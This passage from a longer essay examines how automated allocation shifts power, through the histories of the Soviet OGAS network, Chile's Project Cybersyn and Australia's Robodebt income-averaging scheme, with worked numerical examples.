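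The idea also had political appeal. *Normalizing Soviet Cybernetics* (Peters, 2012) explains that after Stalin's death in 1953, scientists tired of political oppression liked the supposedly neutral mathematics of cybernetics, while party officials liked its promise of control over information without Stalin's violence. The scientists' hope resembled Comte's, but the officials supported the same science as a better way to stay in charge.

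Anatoly Kitov, a military engineer, made the first proposal. Another review of Peters's book, Mamali's *How Not to Network a Nation* (2017), recounts that in 1959 Kitov wrote to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, to suggest automating administration and economic management with computers. Khrushchev never saw the letter, but it reached Leonid Brezhnev, who later succeeded him. In a second letter that year, Kitov proposed that the armed forces and the civilian economy share one network of computer centres. The Communist Party expelled him, and he lost his military post. Malinovsky's *Pioneers of Soviet Computing* (2010) attributes this to Kitov's sharp criticism of the Defence Ministry and to officials' fear of losing power if military computing was reorganized.

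Glushkov planned a network with three levels. About 20,000 computers at factories and other sites would send data to regional centres, which would pass it to Moscow. Mathematical models would turn the data into plans. Authorized users could look up any figure from anywhere in the network. Glushkov also wanted electronic receipts to replace money, but left this out of the official project because the president of the Academy of Sciences thought it would be too controversial. Mamali adds that Glushkov proposed a state dossier on every worker, which fits Raymond Aron's objection to the administration of things.

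The sources disagree about the project's scale and cost. In recollections that Malinovsky reproduces, Glushkov described about 100 large centres, a cost of 20 billion rubles and a return of at least 100 billion over 15 years. Reynolds gives the same cost but describes hundreds of regional centres, 300,000 operators and a 30-year schedule. P2P Foundation's *OGAS* puts the funding that Glushkov sought at 100 billion rubles or more and the expected return at five times the investment. The 100 billion may be the return rather than the funding, since it is five times the 20 billion cost in the other two sources.

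### What a planning computer has to be told

A planning computer cannot work out from factory data what the economy is for. Suppose two ministries share 100 units of steel and 80 units of labour. A batch of tractors takes 2 units of steel and 1 of labour, while a batch of washing machines takes 1 of steel and 2 of labour. If T and W are the numbers of batches, the computer looks for the plan that maximizes aT + bW within two limits:

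- Steel: 2T + W ≤ 100
- Labour: T + 2W ≤ 80

This is a linear program. The weights a and b express how much the planners value a batch of each product, and somebody has to choose them. If both are 1, the best plan is 40 batches of tractors and 20 of washing machines, which uses all the steel and labour. The table shows what happens if b stays at 1 and only a, the weight on tractors, changes.

| Weight on tractors | Batches of tractors | Batches of washing machines | Steel for the tractor ministry | Steel for the washing-machine ministry |
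|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| 1.0 | 40 | 20 | 80 | 20 |
| 1.9 | 40 | 20 | 80 | 20 |
| 2.1 | 50 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

Raising the weight from 1.0 to 1.9 changes nothing, but raising it from 1.9 to 2.1 closes the washing-machine industry. The plan changes abruptly because the best solution to a linear program lies at a corner where limits meet, and a small change in a weight can make a different corner the best one. A minister who used to lobby for steel would have a strong reason to lobby over the weight, especially when it was close to 2. The planners could prevent this by requiring a minimum number of washing machines, but then the ministers could argue about the minimum.

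The computer also needs accurate figures. Suppose the tractor ministry falsely reports that a batch takes 2.5 units of steel. With both weights at 1, the computer now plans 30 batches of tractors and 25 of washing machines, and gives the tractor ministry 75 units of steel. The ministry needs only 60, so it gets an easier target and 15 spare units. The country gets 55 batches instead of 60. Sending the false figure to Moscow over a faster network would not correct it.

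### The quarrel over who should build it

Much of what is known about the early disputes comes from the recollections in *Memoires of Victor Glushkov*, which Glushkov dictated in hospital in January 1982, shortly before he died. He took part in the disputes, so his account needs support from other sources, especially on his opponents' motives.

By this account, which Malinovsky gives at greater length, Deputy Prime Minister Alexei Kosygin asked Glushkov in November 1962 to start work on a computerized system for managing the economy. Glushkov visited about 100 factories, mines and farms in 1963 and spent a week studying the Central Statistical Administration. A government commission then cut the economic part of the proposal and kept only the network. Glushkov recalled that officials burned the rest because it was secret, and that his institute could not keep a copy. The mathematical models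 were therefore gone before the ministries could fight over the weights, leaving only the questions of who would run the computers and who would see the data.

Vadim Starovsky, the head of the Central Statistical Administration, opposed the proposal to let users access any figure from anywhere. He argued that the agency, which Lenin had helped to create, was already doing its job well. In late 1964 the government nevertheless told the agency to revise the project. The agency spent two years on a new version, which it based partly on a count of the documents that reached its offices in two remote regions. Another commission rejected the new version because it covered statistics but not planning.

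Gosplan took over and, according to Glushkov, achieved nothing by 1968 except a decree that let each ministry build its own system. In theory, these systems would later merge into one. Glushkov recalled that "everyone breathed a sigh of relief."

The CIA's *Enterprise-Level Computing in the Soviet Economy* (1987), which an outside contractor wrote from Soviet publications and Western research, also supports the outline of this story. It reports that the Central Statistical Administration and Gosplan both tried to dominate the planned network, and that other officials thought each agency's interests were too narrow for it to serve all the users.

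TheArticle's *The Soviet Internet that never was* attributes the two agencies' opposition to fear of losing influence. The agencies may also have had honest doubts, since according to the CIA report, the necessary hardware did not exist when the government first studied the network in 1964–66.

### The Politburo meeting

News of ARPANET, the American computer network that later grew into the internet, revived official interest at the end of the 1960s. Glushkov recalled begging Andrei Kirilenko, a senior party official, not to set up another commission. Kirilenko set one up anyway, and its members included the finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov.

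The Politburo, the Communist Party's highest decision-making body, considered OGAS on 1 October 1970. Glushkov had expected support from Brezhnev and Kosygin, but their chairs were empty when he entered the room. Reynolds reports that both men were officially attending state functions. In their absence, Garbuzov won support for a counterproposal to install computers at important production sites without linking them.

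BBC's *Why the forgotten Soviet internet was doomed from the start* (2016) reports that Garbuzov told the meeting that machines could already switch hen-house lights on and off, so there was no need for a national network. In Mamali's version of the speech, a machine also played music when a hen laid an egg. The story seems to go back to Glushkov, who was at the meeting and had reason to make his opponent look foolish.

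The BBC article also mentions a rumour that Garbuzov feared OGAS would strengthen the Central Statistical Administration at the Finance Ministry's expense. This is plausible, but the cost of 20 billion rubles could by itself explain a finance minister's objection.

Danny Reviews' *How Not to Network a Nation* quotes Peters's conclusion that the meeting left OGAS "neither fully rejected nor approved". The 1971 party congress did not settle the matter either. According to the CIA report, the congress adopted a grand plan for OGAS, but according to the P2P Foundation page, it endorsed only more local systems. Both accounts could be true if the party kept OGAS as a distant goal and paid for separate computers in the meantime.

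### What the ministries built instead

By the end of 1985, Soviet enterprises had 3,672 automated management systems. According to the CIA report, only 8.4% of the roughly 44,000 industrial enterprises had one after two decades of effort. About a third of enterprises with more than 500 employees had one, so the systems covered more than 8.4% of production. Most systems did little more than collect and process information for accounting, and few enterprises had a direct link to a ministry or regional network.

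Glushkov recalls in his memoir that the ministries held firmly to their own designs. He and his colleagues obtained orders for 600 systems in nine ministries to follow a standard model from the Kuntsevo radio plant. Only the Ministry of Machine Building, which had started late, really complied. The ministries that had already done their own work did not want to give it up, and some just attached the name "Kuntsevo" to what they had.

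The computers rarely took over decisions. Oil enterprises calculated optimal plans, but these bore no relation to the official targets, and workers followed the targets because their bonuses depended on them. A television factory in Lvov installed a system that could schedule supplies to the minute, but planners arranged deliveries only to within three or four months, so the factory lost almost as much working time as before. Of 22 models designed for construction, only two were in practical use a decade later.

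Some enterprises did benefit. The Barnaul Radio Factory raised production by 7% with optimal planning. The Ministry of the Fish Industry gave trawler captains some discretion in choosing plans, and they used the system. The plans they chose were 3–4% better than the traditional ones but 7–8% worse than the computer's best plan.

### Why managers preferred poor records

Long before they had computers, managers had learned to hide how much their factories could produce. Planners usually based each year's target on the previous year's output, a practice known as "planning from the achieved level". Suppose a factory could make 120 machines, its target is 100, and planners add 5 to whatever it produces. If it makes 120, next year's target is 125, which it cannot meet. If it makes 102, next year's target is 107, and the manager can expect another bonus.

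Supplies were also unreliable, so managers asked for more than they needed and hoarded the surplus. They borrowed output from the next month to meet this month's target, and paid idle workers when materials had not arrived. To get missing supplies, they used personal connections (*blat*) and *tolkachi*, fixers who obtained goods outside the official plan.

An integrated computer system threatened these practices because it could compare records automatically. If a factory claimed too much metal per machine, its purchasing figures would no longer match its production figures. If it paid wages during a stoppage, auditors could find the payment in the records. With paper records, officials might never notice such discrepancies, and managers could blame any they did notice on calculation errors. The CIA report says a system collecting data directly from the shop floor would leave a director "naked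 before his critics". It suggests this is one reason factories installed so few automatic sensors and many programs produced simple lists instead of comparisons.

Honest reports did not necessarily help a factory either. The ministry kept cutting the Barnaul factory's requests for supplies even when accurate computer calculations supported them. The boss in Powell's model makes the same kind of cut. If a ministry expects every factory to exaggerate and cuts all requests by a fifth, a factory that needs 100 units gets only 80 if it asks for 100, but gets all 100 if it asks for 125.

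False reporting therefore predates the computers, so it is poor evidence that automation moved competition into the data. It does show that an existing contest over data can affect whether and how computers are used. Managers had little reason to want a system that would expose them, so they tended to keep old record-keeping methods or use computers that posed no threat. They were mainly protecting their bonuses, supplies and control of information, and the report offers little evidence that they cared about ranking above other managers.

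### Rivalry, hardware or planning itself

Peters (2016), in *The Soviet Internet*, blames the failure of OGAS on infighting between institutions. He rejects technological backwardness as an explanation because the Soviet armed forces had working computer networks. In his book, which Mamali quotes, Peters calls the economy "hierarchical on paper and heterarchical in practice", meaning that officials answered to several competing authorities instead of one chain of command. On this view, the ministries behaved more like rival firms than parts of one state.

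The historian Slava Gerovitch puts more weight on the reformers' dependence on the government. In the abstract of a 2008 article, reproduced in P2P Foundation's *Why the Soviet Union Did Not Build a Nationwide Computer Network*, he follows the proposals through a maze of party and government agencies that debated and revised them. *A lost cyber utopia* (2020) quotes the article's central point, that the reformers relied on "a technological tool whose uses the government itself defined". Gerovitch's history of Soviet cybernetics, which Peters's earlier article draws on, shows that the field had once attracted reformers but came to serve the existing order under Brezhnev.

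These explanations overlap, but they imply different outcomes if Brezhnev had ordered the agencies to cooperate. If rivalry was the main obstacle, the order might have produced OGAS. Glushkov seems to have believed this, since he complained that the leaders of the space and nuclear programmes had a protector in the Politburo and he did not. If Gerovitch is right, the order might have produced a network but no reform, because the same leaders would have decided what to use it for.

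Hardware mattered more than Peters's argument suggests. Soviet engineers linked computers for a few top-priority military networks, but that doesn't prove that industry could have equipped 20,000 sites. In the 1980s, the most widely used mainframes still broke down about once a week. But according to the CIA report, users had stopped naming equipment as their main problem by then, and the economic environment was "more decisive" than technical shortcomings. Managers who had a working computer still used it mostly for accounts.

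Cost alone is not a convincing explanation. The same report cites expected spending of 24.5 billion rubles on computing in the Soviet economy between 1966 and 1985, which is more than Glushkov's estimate for OGAS. The comparison is rough, because that figure includes machines for controlling industrial processes, and Glushkov's estimate may have been far too low. He told Kosygin that OGAS would be more complicated than the space and nuclear programmes combined. Still, the state found a similar amount of money for computers that the ministries did not have to share.

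Some opponents objected to central planning itself rather than to losing control of it. Glushkov recalled that several economists, including Evsei Liberman, openly opposed him from 1964. They convinced Kosygin that economic reform would cost no more than the paper for the decree. The P2P Foundation page on OGAS adds that some liberals resented the project as excessive central control. Their doubts look reasonable given what happened in the enterprises. According to a Soviet assessment quoted in the CIA report, designers built their models around the official planning procedure, while real planning worked quite differently and relied on information that was hard to formalize.

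Rivalry between agencies is therefore the best-supported reason the Soviet Union built thousands of separate systems instead of a network. But the network might have failed even if the agencies had cooperated. Planners would still have needed honest figures from managers who gained by hiding them, and somebody would have had to choose the weights.

OGAS never ran, so its history is evidence only about conflict over adopting a machine allocator. Ministers and agency heads clearly expected the network to shift power, but nobody can tell whether they would have fought less once it was in place. Chile's Project Cybersyn did go into partial operation, and the automated payments in Bihar ran long enough for researchers to measure their effects.

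Glushkov did design a much smaller allocation system, for rooms at his own institute. His deputies had failed for six months to divide up the space, partly because departments gave conflicting figures for what they needed. Glushkov's memoir describes a procedure that took control of these figures away from the departments. A technical worker would keep the records, and the chief engineer would set a standard amount of space for each type of equipment. Departments could no longer gain rooms by counting the same workplace twice. But the procedure also set priorities based partly on the results of "socialist competition", official Soviet contests for the best work performance, so a department that wanted more space now had a reason to outrank the others.

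## Who designs and operates the system: Chile's Project Cybersyn

Chile got further with its network than the Soviet Union did with OGAS. Between late 1971 and September 1973, a small team built parts of a computer system for state-run industry, and the government used one part to get through a national strike. The project's history therefore shows who gained influence from a working system, as well as who fought over the plans.

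Salvador Allende, a socialist, became president in November 1970 and began to nationalize major industries. By the end of 1971, the state had taken over more than 150 enterprises and was running twelve of the country's twenty largest companies, according to Medina's *How to Manage a National Economy* (2024). The government replaced the old managers with appointees called interventors and divided these posts equally among the political parties, regardless of the talent each party had to offer. Medina's *Designing Freedom, Regulating a Nation* (2006) reports that some workers refused to listen to a manager from a rival party, which led to rounds of party meetings and negotiations. It also reports that Communists complained that some interventors had taken their predecessors' place, with similar houses and cars. People were already competing for posts and rank, and nothing in Cybersyn's design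 changed how the government filled those posts.

The project began with Fernando Flores, a 28-year-old engineer and the general technical manager of CORFO, the state development agency that ran the nationalized firms. In July 1971 he wrote to Stafford Beer, the British consultant who had imagined the Liberty Machine, to ask for advice. Beer came to Chile that November for a fee of $500 a day. Most of the early Chilean team were Flores's friends. Allende approved the plan and insisted that the system should decentralize power, reduce bureaucracy and give workers a part in management.

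### The four components

The telex network, called Cybernet, was to connect every nationalized firm with CORFO. Telex machines send typed messages over telephone lines or radio links, and the state telecommunications company had 400 of them in storage. The team could use only one mainframe computer, so the factories sent their figures to Santiago instead of processing them on site. Team members sometimes won over factory managers by offering them a free telex machine, and private factory owners asked to join so they could get one too.

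Cyberstride, the statistical software, was to check the figures and raise an alarm when something looked wrong. CHECO, an economic simulator, was to let officials try out a policy before adopting it. The fourth component was an operations room where senior officials would look at the results and decide what to do.

### From the factory floor to an alarm

Engineers first visited each plant, charted how materials moved through it, and chose about five indicators to watch. They set a normal range for each. One of these indicators was the share of employees absent from work, which the team used to measure "social unease".

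A hypothetical textile mill has 400 workers and a normal absence rate of 4–8%. One day 60 workers, or 15%, are absent. The mill telexes the figure to CORFO, and staff at ECOM, the state computer company, run it through the mainframe. The program would ignore 6%, but 15% is outside the normal range, so it estimates whether the rise is temporary or the start of a lasting change.

Cyberstride did this with Bayesian forecasting, which revises the probability of each explanation as new figures arrive. Suppose that only one such jump in ten lasts, and that the next day's figure has a 90% chance of also being high if the jump is lasting and a 10% chance if it is a blip. After a second high figure, the probability of a lasting change is (0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1), or 50%. After a third, it is 90%. The real program also distinguished between a sudden step and different kinds of trend.

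Under Beer's plan, the alarm would go only to the mill's interventor, who would have a fixed time to solve the problem. If the absences continued after that, the team would inform the committee in charge of the textile sector, and later CORFO's general management. If nobody solved the problem, it would reach the operations room, where an assistant behind the wall would stick a label with the mill's name onto a coloured panel. The panel was green for problems at the enterprise level, yellow for the sector level and red for the level above.

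The time allowed for recovery determined how much independence a manager had. With ten days, the mill's interventor could probably settle a dispute before the committee heard of it, but with one day the committee would almost always find out. Engineers worked out a suitable period for each firm, a task Beer called "designing freedom". By choosing this seemingly technical parameter, they limited the managers' power.

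The operators do not seem to have respected the time managers were supposed to have before CORFO learned of a problem. Isaquino Benadof, who led the Chilean programmers, told Medina that his office received the factories' figures every afternoon, ran them through the computer and sent the results to CORFO's telex room without notifying the interventors. *Cybernetic Revolutionaries*, Medina's 2011 book on the project, uses the team's telexes to give a slightly different account, in which ECOM responded to an out-of-range figure by alerting the enterprise, the telex room and the project's director, Raúl Espejo, at the same time. The accounts disagree about whether the factory was told, but in both, CORFO learned of the problem without waiting. The staff could take away the managers' protected time without changing the software, because it depended entirely on whom they chose to notify.

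### What ran and what stayed on paper

The team had hoped to finish by October 1972. The table compares its plans with what existed when the military overthrew Allende in September 1973.

| Component | Plan | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Telex network | Daily figures from every nationalized firm | The only part in regular government use |
| Statistical software | Early warning of production problems | Ran from March 1972, with results a few days late |
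| Economic simulator | Tests of economic policies | Never got past the experimental stage |
| Operations room | A place for decisions, with simpler versions in factories | One prototype, never in operation |

According to Allende's annual message to Congress, by May 1973 the system included 26.7% of nationalized industries, or more than 100, which earned half of the sector's revenue. The figures include every firm that had joined "to some degree", so they do not show that 100 managers relied on Cyberstride.

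In *Cybersyn, big data, variety engineering and governance* (2022), Espejo recalls that the team called the system's delay of a few days "almost real time". An interventor could see empty looms without waiting for a computer in Santiago, so a late alarm was of little use in the factory. In online notes on Medina's book, the statistician Cosma Shalizi considers the software a complete flop as an early warning system. The figures were more useful to the central government. After the strike of October 1972, CORFO compiled them into a daily report for the president. The data were several days old, but economic statistics had previously taken six months.

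The operations room looked more advanced than it was. Its screens showed slides from projectors behind the wall, and graphic designers drew every chart by hand. Allende tried the buttons on the last day of 1972, but the summer heat had made the electronics malfunction. The wrong slides appeared, and he told the team to keep going.

### The October strike

In October 1972, truck owners started a national strike against the government's plans for a state trucking company. Shopkeepers, bank clerks and professional associations joined in. Flores proposed a command centre in the presidential palace for about 35 people, including the president, the cabinet, party leaders and trade unionists. Specialized centres for transport, energy, food supplies and other areas reported to it, mostly over Cybersyn's telex machines. The network carried about 2,000 messages a day.

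If a factory ran out of fuel, its interventor could telex the sector committee, which asked other enterprises to help. Officials could also find out which roads were open and where the government still had trucks. Gustavo Silva, who ran energy at CORFO, credited the telex network with coordinating 200 trucks with loyal drivers to counter the effects of a strike by 40,000 drivers.

The strike was the one time Cybersyn's equipment clearly helped to allocate scarce goods, but people made the decisions, and a factory short of fuel still had to ask a committee for it. Shalizi points out that the allocation work did not use Cyberstride or the operations room, and that telegrams would have done as well. The telex let a small group of officials bypass the normal bureaucracy, which probably increased their discretion.

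The network's effect on the strike's outcome is hard to measure. Much of the testimony comes from officials who ran it, and workers also kept production going by defending factories, adapting machines and distributing goods themselves. The strike ended with a political compromise in which Allende brought three senior military officers into the cabinet. When truck drivers struck again in August 1973, the government could use the network to find open roads but could not stop attacks on the vehicles. Twenty people had died by the middle of the month.

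### Who gained influence

The strike made the team more important. A few weeks later one member, Herman Schwember, wrote to Beer that "our actual influence and power has exceeded our best imagination." CORFO set up a directorate to extend the system to more firms. Allende made Flores minister of the economy, an appointment he attributed to the network's success in the strike. Schwember wrote in another letter that Flores hoped to win further support with "a certain myth" about his scientific qualifications. In August 1973, at age 30, Flores became general secretary of the government.

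Most factory workers never heard of Cybersyn. The engineers had explicit instructions to model the factories with workers' committees, but Medina found that they often talked down to the workers, or ignored them and dealt with the managers. This finding rests on an interview with Tomás Kohn, who modelled textile factories for the project. Espejo remembers engineers agreeing the indicators with both managers and workers. Both accounts may be right about different factories, but workers elsewhere would not have learned of the system from an agreement at one plant.

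Some of the engineers' methods also favoured management. They used time analysis, a technique employers had developed to get more output from workers, and so risked building the old priorities into the computer models. Schwember later wrote that workers should have channels for feedback at every level of the system, but should also learn to accept and even demand expert advice, to "avoid confusion of their role".

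The designers of the operations room also took a gender hierarchy for granted. Beer assumed that the men in the chairs would not know how to type, since female secretaries did that work. Large buttons on the armrests would let the men do without "the girl between themselves and the machinery", and they could thump a button to make a point. Beer also said that the buttons would make the room suitable for workers' committees, which is plausible, because most factory workers could not type either. But Medina argues that the designers pictured the worker as a man in a factory and expected men to keep power.

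These inequalities were common in Chile at the time and did not start with the engineers. But Cybersyn was supposed to reduce them, so their persistence counts against the claim that handing allocation to machines removes status competition. Access to the system followed the existing order, with officials and experts at the top, managers below them and workers mostly outside, though the experts' influence within the government was new.

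That influence was much weaker in the factories. Espejo and Benadof had no authority to make a state firm use Cybersyn, and the team was frustrated that managers had to be reminded to send their daily figures. Raimundo Beca, the interventor at the electrical appliance maker MADEMSA, supported the project. He recalled that employees used the indicators to calculate bonuses and to encourage collective rather than individual output. This suggests that shared figures could make colleagues less competitive, but it is one manager's recollection, and the factory dropped the project when Beca left.

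### Beer's defence

Beer shared many of these complaints. He saw Cybersyn as a network of people and machines whose parts were meant to work only as a whole. After the October strike, he argued that workers should control the system and build the models of their own factories, since nobody knew a plant better than the people who spent their lives in it. The team drew up training programmes for workers and planned simpler operations rooms with blackboards in the factories.

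In April 1973 Kohn wrote to Beer that he had not met a single manager who was really motivated by the central idea. He said people accepted the project as a tool for "a more effective traditional management", and that it might even add to the bureaucracy. Eight days later Beer finished the report "On Decybernation". He warned that a government that adopted the tools separately would get "an old system of government with some new tools", and that the tools could then become "instruments of oppression".

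Beer seems to have been right to worry. Members of Chilean opposition parties wrote to praise the design minus the workers' participation, and the repressive governments of Brazil and South Africa invited Beer to build similar systems for them. The protections for factories and workers were mostly habits and procedures, which a new owner could drop while keeping the telex machines and the software.

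As a defence of Cybersyn, however, the argument is hard to test because nobody ever put the whole system into practice, so its supporters can blame any failure on the missing parts. It also assumes that the right structure would resolve problems of power. Espejo objected to this in early 1973, in comments on a draft of one of Beer's lectures. He wrote that cybernetics studied control, but "there is for instance the problem of power", and that ignoring it could lead to social repression. Beer replied that he could not write his next book in a single lecture.

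Giving workers control might not have solved the problem either. *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* cites a study of worker participation in Allende's Chile by Juan Espinosa and Andrew Zimbalist, who observed that workers' representatives tend to grow apart from their colleagues and become "a new class of privileged administrators". If only a few representatives at each factory had learned to use Cybersyn, that skill could have given them a new source of status on the shop floor.

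### Was it a faction's project?

A harsher critique, Jack Chadwick's *The Misadventures of Cybersyn* (Jacobin, 2024), questions the motives behind the project. It describes how a strike at the Yarur textile mill on the eve of May Day 1971, when workers demanded that the state take over their factory, threw Allende's coalition into disarray. Chadwick argues that a small, ambitious faction in the government decided to exploit the confusion and strengthen its own position by putting Cybersyn at the centre of economic policy. The German version (Jacobin, June 2024) adds that some members of the coalition came to see the project as counter-revolutionary.

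The faction would have had a natural base in MAPU, a small party of young intellectuals within the coalition. Flores had helped found the party and held the highest post of any member at CORFO. Figueroa (2023), in *The Political Sins of Cybernetics*, notes that many of Cybersyn's engineers also began their political careers there. The timing fits too, since Flores wrote to Beer less than three months after the Yarur strike began.

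But Flores was already powerful. He told Medina that he had not needed to convince anyone, because the project cost so little compared with the rest of CORFO's budget. His promotion came after a crisis that nobody could have planned for in 1971, and as minister he distanced himself from Cybersyn. By February 1973, Beer was writing that his relationship with Flores had "almost wholly collapsed". Flores may have started the project out of ambition, a belief in cybernetics or both. There is much better evidence that it helped his career than that he started it for that purpose.

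### What the coup cut short

Allende asked the team to move the operations room to the presidential palace a few days before the military overthrew his government on 11 September 1973. He died on the day of the coup. Officers tried to understand the system, failed, and dismantled the room.

Nobody can therefore know whether training would have brought workers into the system or whether experts and party appointees would have kept them out. Managers had little reason to lie as long as most alarms had few consequences, and it is unclear how they would have behaved if their figures had mattered more. Shalizi points out that they could have hidden problems, exaggerated them or tried to get easier goals, as Soviet managers did, and that Medina's book does not discuss this.

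Even a finished Cybersyn would probably not have tested whether machine allocation ends competition. Shalizi argues that it would have become what people now call a dashboard, a display of indicators with warnings, and that it was "in no sense a planning system". Cyberstride compared each factory with its own normal range but had no objective for weighing one factory's claim against another's. It could report that a textile mill and a tyre plant were both short of fuel, but it could not determine which should get the last delivery. An alarm might have brought a factory more help, but officials would still have decided how much, and managers would have had the usual reasons to lobby them.

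The designers of Cybersyn's operations room put in seven chairs, partly because psychologists thought people could handle about seven channels of information at once and partly because an odd number would prevent tied votes.

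## Automated welfare decisions and where officials' discretion goes

Cybersyn's engineers limited the power of factory managers by choosing how many days each had to solve a problem. People who write software for welfare agencies make similar choices, and a single choice can affect hundreds of thousands of claimants. Bovens and Zouridis argued in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002) that automation moves discretion from the caseworkers who meet the public to the people who design the system.

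### One grant application, before and after

The main example is Dutch student grants. Officials at the State Student Grants Department used to decide which applicants were gifted and poor enough for a grant, and how much each should get. Some officials phoned students to ask how they were doing, but officials could also be arbitrary. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone who could afford a car could pay for their own education. Students who knew this had a good reason to hide that they had a car.

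Suppose a shopkeeper's daughter applies for a grant. In the early 1960s, an official might have guessed her father's income because he kept poor accounts, and given her less than he would give a boy because she could sew her own clothes. By the early 1980s, a computer proposed the amount and the official pressed a button to accept it. After a 1986 law set out the assessment in detail, a clerk typed in her form and the computer decided, with a person assessing her case only if she objected. By around 2000, applicants increasingly entered the data themselves, and the agency could get income figures from the tax authorities.

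Whether she could sew made no difference to the computer's decision. But somebody had to turn the law into instructions, which meant choosing definitions and giving vague terms an exact meaning. The designers of the grants system programmed the rules on travel expenses in a way that a court later rejected. When a designer misreads a rule, the mistake affects everyone's case, not just those handled by one caseworker. Bovens and Zouridis therefore compare this work to legislation and argue that parliament should be able to check it.

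Automation can also remove useful discretion. Dutch drivers who proved that a traffic sign was missing could once get a lower fine, but the automated system introduced in 1990 did not allow this.

Both examples come from one country and from agencies whose if-then rules were easy to program. Bovens and Zouridis left open whether teaching, nursing and policing would change in the same way.

### How Robodebt invented debts

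Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, changed how Centrelink, the government's benefits service, compared the earnings people reported with tax office figures. Centrelink had long made this comparison, although the law bases many welfare payments on what a person earns each fortnight and the tax office's figures cover longer periods, often a whole year. *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017), a report by the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, describes the change.

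| | Manual review | Robodebt from 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | About 20,000 of the riskiest mismatches a year | About 783,000 reviews planned for 2016–17 |
| Evidence of earnings | An officer asked the recipient, then the employer | The recipient had to provide it |
| If evidence was missing | The officer could average annual income, but only after trying everything else | The software averaged it automatically |

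Averaging divides the total income evenly among the fortnights. In a simplified example, a benefit pays A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$300. Two people each earn A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the tax year and nothing for the second half. Both claim the benefit for 13 fortnights and report no earnings, but one does so honestly after losing the job, while the other does so fraudulently while still working.

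Each person earned A$26,000, which the software spreads evenly over 26 fortnights, or A$1,000 a fortnight. At that income, the benefit should have been lower by 0.5 × (1,000 − 300) = A$350 a fortnight, or A$4,550 over 13 fortnights.

| | Honest claimant | Dishonest claimant |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings per fortnight on the benefit | A$0 | A$2,000 |
| Correct debt | A$0 | A$6,500 |
| Debt from averaging | A$4,550 | A$4,550 |

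The software sends both the same bill. Robodebt could also add a 10% penalty, which would bring it to A$5,005.

Deanna Amato was in much the same position as the honest claimant. In an article on Austaxpolicy, Peter Whiteford, an expert witness for the royal commission that later investigated the scheme, quotes her evidence that she had worked full-time for the first six months of the tax year, then stopped to study. According to her lawyers' court filing, *Written Submissions of the Applicant* (Brumby-Rendell, 2019), she had received A$2,882 in student benefits over five fortnights, and the department concluded that she should repay A$2,504 of this, plus a penalty of A$250. It had averaged her café pay over the whole year. After she sued, officials obtained records from her employer and bank and found that she had been overpaid by A$1.48, according to Victoria Legal Aid's *Explainer* (2019).

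Her irregular income was normal for someone on benefits. Whiteford found that among recipients with earnings, fewer than 3% of those on youth payments and about 5% of those on the main unemployment benefit had a stable income throughout the year. More than 90% of those whose income varied had periods when it differed from their average by over A$100 a fortnight.

### Making claimants prove their innocence

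A recipient could avoid averaging by entering the correct earnings for each fortnight, but many did not know this. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), which reproduces the commission's overview, says that staff deliberately left the compliance team's phone number out of the letters to make people respond online. The debts went back five years or more, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. In trials in 2015, only about 40% of recipients had made contact, so the designers could expect the software to average most people's income. By late January 2017 it had averaged the incomes of 99,404 people, 76% of those the online system had dealt with.

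Replying could also cause a debt. A security guard, whom Glenn calls Mr S, confirmed his annual income online because the figure was correct. The software then averaged it and billed him A$3,777. Officials reduced the debt to zero after he complained.

Ms H, another of Glenn's cases, left her job in November 2010, moved house and then claimed benefits. The software assumed she had worked all year and calculated a debt of A$5,875. Her old employer had changed hands several times, and she could not get payslips. When she asked Centrelink to contact the business, an official told her this was her responsibility, although officials had legal powers to demand the records and she did not. Her debt also eventually fell to zero.

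The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to the Federal Court judgment *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026). Officials took some of the money from tax refunds and bank accounts.

### The officials behind the software

Robodebt's designers went beyond their discretion, because the law did not allow them to prove a debt by income averaging alone. Government lawyers had raised this problem in 2014. In February 2015, officials told ministers that the plan would need a change in the law. The version that went to the cabinet weeks later did not mention averaging and said no new law was necessary.

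The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that Mark Withnell, a senior official in the department that designed Robodebt, had intentionally misled colleagues in another department while they prepared the cabinet proposal. It also found that Serena Wilson, a senior official in that second department, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman's investigation in 2017. The commission classed both acts as serious corrupt conduct but did not refer either official to prosecutors, because much of its evidence would be inadmissible in a criminal trial. It cleared the other four people it investigated of corrupt conduct. They included Scott Morrison, the minister who had approved work on the plan and later became prime minister.

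The deception weakened one of the main checks on the scheme. Glenn's report criticized the letters and the burden on recipients, and noted that the department had not estimated how many debts would be too high. But the report concluded that the debts were accurate, given the information the department had. Robodebt continued for another two and a half years. Beach notes that the government also kept averaging even though an administrative tribunal repeatedly ruled against it.

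A claimant who won at the tribunal could get one debt cancelled, but the software stayed the same. Amato's case had a much wider effect. In November 2019 the government stopped raising debts by averaging alone, then conceded it had acted unlawfully in her case. It had already returned the A$1,710 taken from her tax refund and paid her A$92 in interest.

### Findings and compensation

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) reported in July, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", and made 57 recommendations. It wanted agencies to explain automated decisions in plain language, give people a clear way to seek a review, and let independent experts examine the algorithms. It also asked the government to consider giving a public body the power to audit them.

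The inquiry made public thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had not seen when they settled a class action for A$112 million in 2021. The documents supported a new claim that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had recklessly ignored the possibility. In June 2026 Beach approved a second settlement of up to A$548.5 million, including A$475 million in compensation. Garbutt-Young's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* reported that about 125,000 people had registered for a share.

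People who repaid an unlawful debt can get A$1,750 without further evidence, or ask for an individual assessment that may result in a larger payment. The settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after someone close to them died, if a Robodebt contributed to the death. The administrators expect to finish the payments by July 2028.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

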